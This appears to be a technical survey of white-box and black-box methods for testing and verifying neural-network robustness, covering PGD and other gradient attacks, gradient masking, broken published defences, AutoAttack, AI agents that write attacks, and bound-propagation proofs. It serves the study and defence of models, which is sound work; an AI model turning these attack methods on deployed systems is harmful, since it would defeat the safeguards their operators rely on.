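# White-Box and Black-Box Methods for Analysing Neural-Network Robustness

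## What a robustness analysis asks and what access it needs

A neural network is robust if its output stays acceptable when its input changes within stated limits. The network is a function from numbers to numbers that works in layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by stored weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into classes. Its last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer.

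Good accuracy on test data is weak evidence of robustness. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), two research groups independently found an effective way in 2013 to compute small changes that make a network misclassify an input. Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, show a photograph of a traffic light that a leading network classified correctly until they altered a few pixels. They concede that the example is somewhat artificial, since a self-driving car would also have other sensors. Testing more photographs cannot rule out such cases, because the number of possible inputs is practically infinite.

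An analyst has to state which inputs the analysis covers and which outputs are acceptable, and then choose a method. White-box methods use the network's internals, such as its weights, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs.

### Local robustness and the margin

Most analyses consider one input at a time. The analyst fixes an input x₀, such as a photograph, and a distance ε. The network has *local robustness* at x₀ if every input within distance ε of x₀ receives an acceptable output. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) express this as a requirement that f(x) belong to an output set whenever x belongs to an input set. For a classifier, the output set contains every combination of scores in which the desired class scores strictly higher than all others, so a tie counts as a failure. For a network that controls machinery, the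 output set might contain the commands that stay within a hard safety limit.

Papers differ slightly on what the output has to match. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares it with the network's own answer at x₀, while *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses x₀'s label. The choice matters only when the network gets x₀ wrong. The network can then still count as robust under the first definition, but it fails the second even before the input is changed. The definitions here use the correct class.

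The *margin* m(x) is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Local robustness means that the smallest margin over all allowed inputs is above zero, so a margin of zero or less is a violation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) expresses robustness this way by adding a final linear layer that subtracts each class's score from that of the expected class. An allowed input that violates the property is a *counterexample*, which for classifiers is also called an adversarial example.

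A network small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden ReLU units and two classes. The correct class has the fixed score c, and the other class has the score ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so the margin is

m(x) = c − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The reference input is (0, 0), where both ReLU terms are zero and the margin equals c. Each coordinate may move by up to 1, so the allowed inputs fill a square. When both ReLU terms are positive, x₂ cancels and they sum to 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, it is at most 1 + 1 = 2. The smallest margin is therefore c − 2, and the margin takes this value at every point on the edge x₁ = 1. With c = 2.5, the smallest margin is 0.5, so the network is robust. With c = 1.5, it is −0.5, and (1, 0) is one of many counterexamples.

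### Limits on the change

The square in the example comes from limiting the largest change to any one input, known as the ℓ∞ norm of the change. All inputs may change at once, each by up to ε. The other common limit is on Euclidean distance, or the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The same ε allows very different changes under the two limits. If all 3,072 values in a small colour image change by 0.01, the largest change is 0.01 but the Euclidean distance is about 0.55. In the running example, the corner (1, 1) is within the ℓ∞ limit of 1 but outside a Euclidean limit of 1. Here the verdict is the same under either limit, because (1, 0) satisfies both.

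Researchers choose norms partly for convenience. Liu and colleagues observe that the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, are common because they lead to linear constraints, which many solvers handle well. *FocusBranch* (2026) instead limits the number of inputs altered (ℓ0). If only one coordinate of the example may change and c = 1.5, moving x₁ to 1 makes the network fail, while moving x₂ alone never brings the margin below 0.5.

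None of these distances measures meaning. Wicker and colleagues say that a distance between images should ideally reflect how similar they look to a person, but that researchers use the norms in practice. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) allows for better limits by splitting the problem into three conditions on the changed input. The input must be admissible (for instance, pixel values must stay in range, or only the brightness may vary), be close enough to the original, and produce the behaviour the attacker wants. That behaviour may be one particular wrong class, which makes the attack *targeted*, or any wrong class, which makes it *untargeted*. Untargeted counterexamples are easier to find because every targeted counterexample also counts as an untargeted one.

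A local robustness result covers one x₀ and one ε. A designer would like to know whether the network is robust around every input, but verifiers for that global property do not scale to networks as large as local verifiers can handle, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). The usual substitute is to check many inputs and report the share that pass. This is a fair way to compare two networks, but it guarantees nothing about inputs outside the set.

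### Finding a counterexample, proving there is none, estimating how often

A *falsifier* is a method that searches for counterexamples. Anyone who can run the network can confirm a reported counterexample by evaluating the network at that input and seeing the wrong answer. A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the network is robust, because it may have missed one. Each margin that a falsifier computes is an upper limit on the smallest margin. In the example with c = 2.5, the point (0.5, 0) has a margin of 1.5, so the smallest margin is at most 1.5.

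A *verifier* tries to prove that no counterexample exists, typically by computing a lower limit on the margin that holds over the whole allowed region. In the example, each ReLU term is at most 2, so a crude lower limit is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. This limit is correct but too loose to settle the question, because the two terms cannot both reach 2 at the same point. The true minimum of 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 1.5, and the analyst has to narrow that range until its lower end rises above zero or its upper end falls below zero.

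A verifier therefore needs a third verdict. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) treats a verifier as a function that returns 1 when it has proved robustness, −1 when it has found a counterexample and 0 when the attempt is inconclusive. A verifier is *sound* if it never claims to have proved a false property. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "inconclusive" would be sound.

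Liu and colleagues define the terms a little differently. A complete solver, in their sense, never returns "unknown" and is right whenever it returns "violated". They treat stopping after finitely many steps as a separate property, termination. All the methods in their survey are sound and terminating, and some trade completeness for speed. Anyone comparing tools should check which convention applies. Under Liu and colleagues' convention, an incomplete solver can report "violated" for a property that holds, whereas a −1 in *Faster Verified Explanations* always comes with an actual input that violates the property. The crude limit above would therefore give "violated" in Liu and colleagues' convention and 0 in that of *Faster Verified Explanations*. Complete methods resolve such cases by splitting the problem into smaller ones, but the proofs need more computation as networks grow.

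Estimating how often failures occur also requires a probability distribution over inputs. With c = 1.5, if inputs are spread uniformly over the square, 9 in 64 of them, about 14 percent, are counterexamples. If inputs stay within 0.5 of the centre in each coordinate, none are, because the nearest counterexample is 0.75 away. Sampling can support a statistical guarantee, but its reliability depends on how well the assumed distribution matches the inputs the network receives in use.

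Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that a failure rate is the useful measure where nobody can build a system that never fails, which they think is true of many machines that combine software with physical parts. They also describe the task of finding the most likely failure, which is the counterexample with the highest probability under the distribution. This task is halfway between falsification and estimation. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, groups falsification with failure-rate estimation because both work by sampling, and treats formal methods separately.

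### Levels of access

How much a method can do depends on what information it gets from the network. The table shows what each level of access reveals about the running example at the point (0.5, 0) with c = 1.5.

| Access | What the analyst obtains | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | The formula for m | Limits on m over the whole square |
| Gradients | The slope of m: −2 along x₁ and 0 along x₂ | Knowing which way to move |
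| Scores | 1.5 for the correct class, 1.0 for the other | Telling whether one point is worse than another |
| Label | The correct class wins | Telling whether this point is a counterexample |

A *query* is one evaluation of the network on a chosen input. *Score access* and *label access* are the two black-box levels, and NIST calls the corresponding attacks score-based and decision-based. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger. The example suggests why. Moving from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) cuts the margin from 1.5 to 0.5. An analyst with scores can see this progress, but one with only labels can't, because the label stays the same until the margin reaches zero.

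Partial knowledge is also common, such as knowing a network's architecture but not its weights. NIST calls this "gray-box" access. An attacker who can only query a network can also train a substitute, use full access to the substitute to compute adversarial examples, and try them on the real target, where many also work.

Some networks, such as a controller that steers an aircraft, act repeatedly, so each output changes the next input. To analyse them, one needs a simulator, a program that computes how the surroundings respond at each step. The inputs under study are then sequences of disturbances, such as sensor errors or the movements of other traffic, and a counterexample is a sequence that ends in a failure. The simulator supplements the other levels of access, since the controller inside it may be fully known or entirely closed.

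"White-box" and "black-box" are best used to describe methods, not networks. NIST defines the terms by what an attacker knows, which makes sense for security. But an analyst who owns the network usually knows everything about it, so the relevant distinction is how much of that knowledge a method uses. Corso and colleagues count a system as a black box if its model is unknown *or* too complex to reason about explicitly, and they give neural networks with millions or billions of parameters as an example. Size does limit formal verification, and NIST still listed lack of scalability among its limits in 2025. But a network too large to verify may still be open to a gradient attack, because computing its gradients takes only a few times as much work as computing its output.

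More access does not always produce a more informative result. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, with networks trained in the ordinary way on labelled examples. The reinforcement-learning networks were substantially more robust to projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient and returns to the allowed region. Against Square Attack, which uses only queries, this advantage nearly disappeared, with robustness of 11.96 percent versus 11.6 percent. Adversarial examples computed on ordinarily trained substitute networks also still worked. The adversarial examples therefore still existed, and reinforcement learning had mainly made them harder to find using gradients.

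### One problem in three forms

With any level of access, the analyst has to write the search in a form that an algorithm can work on. The most direct form is an optimisation problem that minimises m(x) over all x within distance ε of x₀. A closely related form finds the smallest distance from x₀ at which m(x) is zero or less. *Adversarial Agents* (Domico, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) calls its versions of these Max Loss and Min Norm, where a loss is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the running example, the nearest counterexample lies at distance c/2. That is 0.75 for c = 1.5, inside the limit of 1, and 1.25 for c = 2.5, outside it. The two forms therefore agree on whether there is a counterexample within the limit.

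The analyst can also search a tree of moves for a violation. Suppose each move raises or lowers one coordinate by 0.5. There are four possible moves from (0, 0), and each leads to a point with moves of its own. With c = 1.5, increasing x₁ twice takes the margin from 1.5 to 0.5 and then to −0.5. Wicker and colleagues set up their image attack as a game on such a tree. One player picks a visual feature of the image, and the other picks pixels within it and the direction of the change. The tree contains only the points that its moves can reach, so even an exhaustive search can miss a counterexample between them.

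The remaining form is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model of sequential choice with states, actions, transitions and rewards. In the example, the state is the current point, an action is a move, the transition carries out the move, and the reward is how much the margin falls. The analyst looks for a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximises total reward. On the path just described, both rewards are 1. Rewards along any path add up to the starting margin minus the final margin, so the largest total reward corresponds to the smallest final margin. This correspondence is exact only if later rewards count in full, but many reinforcement-learning set-ups discount them, which favours quick attacks.

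Domico and colleagues build their attack this way. In their Max Loss version, the reward is the fall in the log-probability of the true class. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) also uses the current image as the state. For a single input, the MDP is a roundabout way to write a minimisation, but it is attractive because a trained policy can attack inputs that were not in its training data.

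All three forms work with or without access to the network's internals. PGD uses gradients to minimise the margin, while Square Attack makes random square-shaped changes to an image and keeps those that reduce the margin. Wicker and colleagues search their tree without looking inside the network. They use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which favours branches that did well in trials or have had few trials. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same style of search to a tree whose branches are cases inside the network, such as "x₁ + x₂ is positive" and "x₁ + x₂ is negative". Domico and colleagues' policy receives only the target's outputs. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) gave an attacking policy its target's internal state as well. In two-player games and against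 text-generating language models, this policy outperformed black-box controls both early in training and in the long run.

When an analysis uses a simulator, the choice of method depends more on what the simulator supports than on the network. Corso and colleagues note that a black-box optimiser needs only a safety value for each complete sequence of disturbances. Most methods that plan a path through the simulator's states need a simulator that can replay part of a run exactly or start from a chosen state. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms need only to reset the simulation and step it forward.

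Query access alone cannot establish robustness over a continuous region, because a finite number of queries leaves infinitely many inputs untried. Queries can establish it when combined with a known limit on how fast the margin changes. In the example, that limit came from reading the weights, and it is a fall of at most 2 for each unit of ℓ∞ distance. With c = 2.5, a single query at the centre then gives a margin of 2.5, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere in the square.

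## Attacking with the network's own gradients

An analyst who has a network's weights can compute how steeply the margin rises or falls along each input coordinate. These slopes form the *gradient*, and a step against it lowers the margin. A gradient attack repeats such steps until it finds a counterexample or runs out of time. If it runs out of time, the network may be robust, or its gradients may have been useless for finding a counterexample. Many published defences got good results because their gradients were useless in this way.

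### From slopes to a step

Software computes gradients by *backpropagation*. It runs the network forward, storing the value at every unit, and then works backwards from the margin one layer at a time. At each layer it multiplies the slopes by the layer's weights. At a ReLU it keeps the slope if the unit's input was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise. Training uses the same procedure to change the weights, whereas an attack keeps them fixed and changes the input.

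In the running example, both ReLU units receive 0.5 at the point (0.5, 0), so each has slope 1 there. Raising either unit's output by 1 lowers the margin by 1. Since x₁ enters both units with weight 1, the margin's slope with respect to x₁ is −1 − 1 = −2. x₂ enters one unit with weight 1 and the other with weight −1, so its contributions cancel and the slope is 0. A single backward pass computes the slopes for all inputs, however many the network has.

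The best way to use the slopes depends on the limit. Under a Euclidean limit, the margin initially falls fastest in the direction opposite the gradient. Under an ℓ∞ limit, moving one coordinate doesn't reduce how far the others can move, so the attack should move every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin, which depends only on the sign of its slope. If the slopes stayed constant, the margin would fall by ε times the sum of their absolute values. This fall can be large in an image with thousands of inputs, even if every slope is small. The *sign attack*, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method, takes this step once.

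### Projected gradient descent

One large step works badly if the slopes change along the way. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the ℓ∞ version as

xₖ₊₁ = Proj(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ))).

Here L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and α is the step size. Proj projects back to the allowed region, which for an ℓ∞ limit means clipping each coordinate that has gone too far. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes it equals log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), so raising the loss is the same as lowering the margin m. With more classes the two can differ, because cross-entropy depends on all the scores and the margin depends on only two.

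In the example with c = 1.5, a limit of 1 and a step size of 0.5, suppose PGD starts at (0.2, 0.5), where the margin is 0.8. Only the unit that receives x₁ + x₂ is active, so the margin's slope in both coordinates is −1 and PGD raises both. At (0.7, 1) the margin is −0.2, which is already a violation. The next step would lead to (1.2, 1.5), but clipping brings it back to (1, 1), where the margin is −0.5, the lowest value in the square.

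At the exact centre, both units receive zero, where ReLU has a corner and therefore no single slope. Software usually treats the slope there as zero. This makes the whole gradient zero, so neither the sign attack nor PGD moves the input.

PGD therefore normally starts from a random point in the allowed region. The diagonals of the square divide it into four triangles of equal area. In the left triangle both units are off, so the margin stays at 1.5 and PGD is stuck. From anywhere inside the other three, PGD reaches a margin of −0.5. A uniformly random start fails with probability 1/4, and five independent starts all fail with probability 1/1,024. On a real network nobody knows what share of starting points fails, so five failed starts don't give a probability that the network is robust.

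The strength of a PGD attack also depends on its step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off after a few iterations, which makes the number of iterations a poor measure of an attack's strength. Their variant, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of iterations. It begins with steps of 2ε to explore the region. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

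### The smallest sufficient change

PGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed limit, while Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's 2017 attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network fail. In Tramèr and colleagues' notation, it maximises L(x) − λ‖x − x₀‖, where λ is the weight given to distance from x₀. If λ is too high, the attack stays near x₀ and fails, and if it is too low, the attack succeeds with a larger change than necessary. A binary search finds the highest λ at which the attack still succeeds.

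If the example uses −m as the loss and the squared Euclidean distance as the penalty, the best point for any λ of 1 or more is (1/λ, 0). Setting λ to 2 gives (0.5, 0), which is still classified correctly, and setting it to 1 gives (1, 0), which is misclassified. The search next tries 1.5, which fails, and then 1.25, which succeeds at (0.8, 0). It converges to λ = 4/3 and a change of 0.75, the distance to the nearest counterexample. An attack that follows gradients would still have to start away from the centre.

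The distance to a counterexample is more informative than a pass-or-fail result at one limit, since every limit of at least 0.75 contains this counterexample. On a real network, the distance found is only an upper bound on the smallest distance, because a better attack might find a closer counterexample. The analyst also has to measure distance in the same norm as the limit. Tramèr and colleagues criticised one evaluation that measured robustness under an ℓ∞ limit but included attacks that minimise Euclidean distance. Because such attacks minimise the wrong distance, they can make a network look more robust than it is.

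### Gradient masking

A defence can stop all these attacks without removing any counterexamples. Suppose its designer adds a final step that rounds the example's margin to the nearest 0.1. The margin then changes only in jumps, and its gradient is zero between them. PGD now fails from every starting point, yet (1, 0) still has a margin of −0.5. This is *gradient masking*, in which a network lacks useful gradients but remains vulnerable. An attack that compares the margin at points some distance apart would still find a direction that lowers it.

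Masking can also arise by accident. With two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy is minus the gradient of the margin times the probability of the wrong class. At a margin of 1.5, that probability is about 0.18. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no decision, but it reduces the probability to about 10⁻⁶⁵, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero. Croce and Hein demonstrated this effect on a published network whose gradient was zero along almost every coordinate. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant.

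They proposed a loss that divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, which makes it independent of the scores' scale. Across 43 networks, the most effective version of PGD left an average of 54.84 percent of images correctly classified with cross-entropy and 50.47 percent with the new loss. Auto-PGD lowered these figures to 54.00 and 48.53 percent, so the choice of loss mattered more than the rule for step sizes. The new loss needs at least three classes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that trained two-class networks for reading ballots often gave one class a probability of exactly 1, which led to zero gradients, and overcomes the problem with a modified version of the same loss.

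### What happened to published defences

Researchers usually report the result of an attack as *robust accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack finds no counterexample. Many test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under the usual ℓ∞ limit, an attack can change each colour value by up to 8 on a 0–255 scale, or about 0.031 on a 0–1 scale.

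Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partially.

Athalye and colleagues chose their method according to what had spoiled the gradient. One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. This encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope. They left the forward pass unaltered and used a smooth approximation of the encoding in the backward pass, a technique they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Robust accuracy fell from 50 percent to 0. Another defence switched off units at random, so each gradient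 reflected only one random draw. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced its robust accuracy to 0 as well. Defences that run long loops of computation can make gradients shrink to nothing or grow without bound. Athalye and colleagues recommend attacking these by searching over different variables that avoid the loop.

The two defences that did not mask gradients both used *adversarial training*, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what was claimed. A network that combined adversarial training with thermometer encoding had a claimed accuracy of 80 percent, but the new attack reduced it to 30 percent, compared with about 50 percent for adversarial training alone. The combined network had trained against an attack that the encoding weakened, so it never learned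 to resist a strong one.

By 2020 nearly all new defences were tested against an *adaptive* attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues took 13 such defences from leading conferences and broke every one using existing techniques. The original evaluations had mostly reused attacks built for some earlier defence. The 13 are not a random sample, because the team picked them to illustrate different ideas, but it did so before knowing the results.

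One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change in the input changes which values are kept and makes the scores jump. The gradient at a point therefore describes only a tiny area around it. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average gradient of the surrounding area from 20,000 random perturbations, and ran the attack for 100 steps. Robust accuracy fell from a claimed 13.1 percent to 0 for the ordinary version, and from a claimed 50.0 percent to 0.16 percent for the adversarially trained version.

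Other cases had little to do with gradients. One defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise and watching how the network's scores changed. PGD's examples had been misclassified with unusually high confidence, while the Carlini–Wagner attack's examples lay so close to the boundary between classes that noise moved them back across it. Tramèr and colleagues made the scores match those of an ordinary photograph from another class and averaged over the noise. Detection fell from a claimed 71.4 percent to 0. Another defence combined three networks with so much randomness that it misclassified even unaltered test images 5 to 10 percent of the time, so an attacker only had to submit the same image repeatedly.

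### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed because of masking:

- The sign attack does better than PGD.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although it has less information.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples where gradients found none.
- A larger ε does not increase the success rate.
- The attack falls short of 100 percent success even with no limit on the change.

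PGD started only from the centre of the running example would show several of these signs. It never moves from there, so raising ε doesn't help. Yet counterexamples fill 9/64 of the square, and 20 random samples would include at least one about 95 percent of the time. The networks trained by reinforcement learning in the previous section showed another sign when they lost their advantage against Square Attack.

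A defence can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list of signs as a sufficient test, though it does not cover every kind of masking. They focused on defences that inject noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might be incomplete.

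The remedy is to adapt the attack to the defence, which can also show that a defence works. *Keep It Real* (2025) evaluates defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. The Hyperprior model did well against attacks that computed gradients through the compressor, but its robust accuracy collapsed under black-box attacks and attacks using substitute gradients. Two models that produce more realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy under the same adapted attacks. Against one of them, PGD with the true gradients was the strongest attack or close to it, as one would expect if nothing were masking the gradients.

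### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adapting an attack to a defence takes skill and time, and readers can't easily tell whether a defence's designers tried hard enough to break it. Croce and Hein therefore assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of Auto-PGD. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the scale-free loss and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth is the query-based Square Attack. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

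For 48 of 49 published networks without randomness, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack that needed far more computation. The table shows Croce and Hein's results for three CIFAR-10 networks, as percentages of test images still classified correctly.

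| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Controlling Neural Level Sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the adversarially trained network, the gradient attacks give nearly the same results and Square Attack is weaker, as is usual. On the second network, the cross-entropy attack alone would have suggested almost perfect robustness. On k-Winners-Take-All, FAB is completely ineffective, and Square Attack, the black-box attack, is the strongest. Each of the four attacks, run alone, would have overstated the robustness of at least one of these networks by 9 points or more.

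AutoAttack became the standard test partly because it takes no expertise to use and partly because RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses it to rank networks. The best CIFAR-10 entry under the usual ℓ∞ limit has a robust accuracy of 73.71 percent and classifies 93.68 percent of unaltered images correctly. An ordinarily trained network scores 94.78 percent on unaltered images and 0 percent under attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy is 42.66 percent. *VanillaBench* (2026), which takes its robust networks from the leaderboard, counts 98 for this CIFAR-10 setting, published between 2018 and 2024, so the top score is about two years old.

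*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, limits its leaderboard to networks that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when classifying and contain no optimisation loop. These rules exclude the main causes of masking that Athalye and colleagues had identified. They make a standard attack more reliable, but also exclude some defences that might work.

AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. It measured 75.28 percent robust accuracy for MeanSparse, a method that modifies an already trained network, which would have put MeanSparse first on the RobustBench leaderboard. Auto-PGD with BPDA reduced that to 73.10 percent, below the current leader. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts alongside Auto-PGD lowered the figure for k-Winners-Take-All from AutoAttack's 18.50 percent to 7.40 percent, which RobustBench now lists. Croce and Hein had proposed AutoAttack as a minimum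 test, and RobustBench's organisers invite adaptive attacks and record the lowest robust accuracy found.

One network on the leaderboard has been proved robust on 32.24 percent of test images, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64 percent. Its true robust accuracy lies between the two, so AutoAttack overestimates it by at most 0.4 percentage points. But this network is weak, with only 44.73 percent accuracy on unaltered images, and the leaderboard lists no proved figure for its strongest entries. Their scores are upper limits on robust accuracy and don't show how much a better attack would lower it.

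### Attacks written by AI agents

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own. Researchers have since tried to automate them with AI agents that read a defence's code and write the attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 75 defences of image classifiers, 51 from real research code and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. A defence counted as broken if the attack cut accuracy to less than half its original level.

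The agents followed the steps a person would, which were to get the defence running, make it differentiable, try the sign attack to check that the gradient was useful, and then extend the attack to PGD. The most successful agent on the real code, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running, made 22 differentiable, got the sign attack to work on 13 and broke 11 with PGD, so 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a usable gradient. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that version lacked. Giving the agents a published attack on the same defence did not help significantly.

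These results date from early 2025 and improved within months. In the later conference version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the real defences and 79 percent of the exercises. Their strongest ensemble of agents broke 37 and 87 percent. In *Claudini* (2026), agents improved on more than 30 existing gradient attacks against language models, mostly by recombining and tuning their parts. The paper proposes such automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

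## Proving robustness by bounding every layer

A verifier works with ranges of values instead of single values so that it can cover every input in the allowed region at once. *Bound propagation* starts from the range of each input and computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed anywhere in the region. These limits are always correct, apart from rounding errors in the arithmetic, but they are often too loose to prove robustness.

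### Intervals

The simplest version, *interval bound propagation*, keeps a lower and an upper bound for every unit, which it can store as a midpoint and a radius. For a linear layer, the new midpoint is the layer's ordinary output at the old midpoints. The new radius is the sum of the old radii, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero. The method takes about as much computation as two queries.

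In the running example with c = 2.5, both inputs have midpoint 0 and radius 1. Each hidden unit therefore receives a value with midpoint 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, and its output lies between 0 and 2. These intervals give a lower limit of only −1.5 on the margin, although the true minimum is 0.5.

The range of each hidden unit is exact, so the loss of precision comes entirely from the last step, which adds the two units' worst cases. The intervals give the range of each unit separately and don't capture the fact that x₂ pushes the two units in opposite directions.

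Interval bounds get looser as a network gets deeper. Suppose a layer turns x₁ and x₂ into 0.6(x₁ + x₂) and 0.6(x₁ − x₂). Two such layers in a row multiply each input by 0.72, so after 20 layers, inputs between −1 and 1 end up within about 0.04 of zero. But the radius of the interval bounds grows by a factor of 1.2 at every layer, which gives a final range of about −38 to 38.

Recurrent networks, which reapply the same layer for each item in a sequence, are especially prone to this. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports that interval bounds collapse over long inputs on two standard designs, the GRU and the LSTM, but not on networks that update each stored value separately by multiplying it by a non-negative number. In those networks no stored value affects another, so bounding each value separately ignores less dependence.

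### Lines in place of the ReLU

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps each limit as a linear formula for as long as possible and turns it into a number only at the end. The obstacle is the ReLU, which is not linear. Suppose a unit receives a value z between ℓ and u. If ℓ is at least zero, the ReLU just returns z, and if u is at most zero, it returns 0. Both cases are linear and lose nothing. If the range includes both signs, the unit may be on or off, and CROWN encloses the ReLU between two lines:

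αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin, written as a linear formula in the last hidden layer's outputs. It replaces each output that lowers the margin with that output's upper line, and each output that raises the margin with its lower line. The result is linear in the values those units receive, which are linear in the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN can repeat the substitution until only the network's inputs remain. The minimum of this formula over a box is easy to find, because each input can be set separately to whichever end of its range makes the formula smaller.

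In the example, ℓ = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Both outputs lower the margin, which gives

m(x) ≥ 2.5 − [(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1] − [(x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1] = 0.5 − x₁.

The x₂ terms cancel, which accounts for the dependence that the intervals left out. The lower limit is now −0.5, at x₁ = 1, which is 1 higher than before but still does not prove robustness.

The remaining loss comes from the gaps between the lines and the ReLU. The upper line lies above the ReLU by 1 − |z|/2, which is zero at z = ±2 and largest at z = 0. No input brings both units to the ends of their ranges at once, and the two units' gaps add up to at least 1 everywhere in the square. For example, at (1, 1) the first unit receives 2 and the second receives 0, so the gaps are 0 and 1. At (1, 0), both units receive 1 and each gap is 0.5.

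In a deeper network, CROWN needs ℓ and u for every hidden unit before it can draw the lines, so it repeats the backward substitution for each layer. Tracing 10,000 units back to a layer of 10,000 means storing 100 million coefficients for the upper bounds and as many again for the lower ones. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) identify GPU memory as the practical limit on these methods, because standard implementations keep all the matrices on one GPU. They adapt two techniques from the training of large models to spread the matrices over several GPUs.

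### Gradient ascent on the slopes

The slope α can be chosen freely, and the choice can determine whether a proof succeeds. Suppose a network has one input x₁ between −1 and 1 and the margin 0.25 + ReLU(x₁) − x₁/2. The smallest margin is 0.25, at x₁ = 0. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line gives 0.25 + (α − 0.5)x₁, whose minimum is 0.25 − |α − 0.5|. With α at 0 or 1, this lower limit is −0.25, which doesn't show that the margin is always positive. With α = 0.5, it is 0.25, the true minimum.

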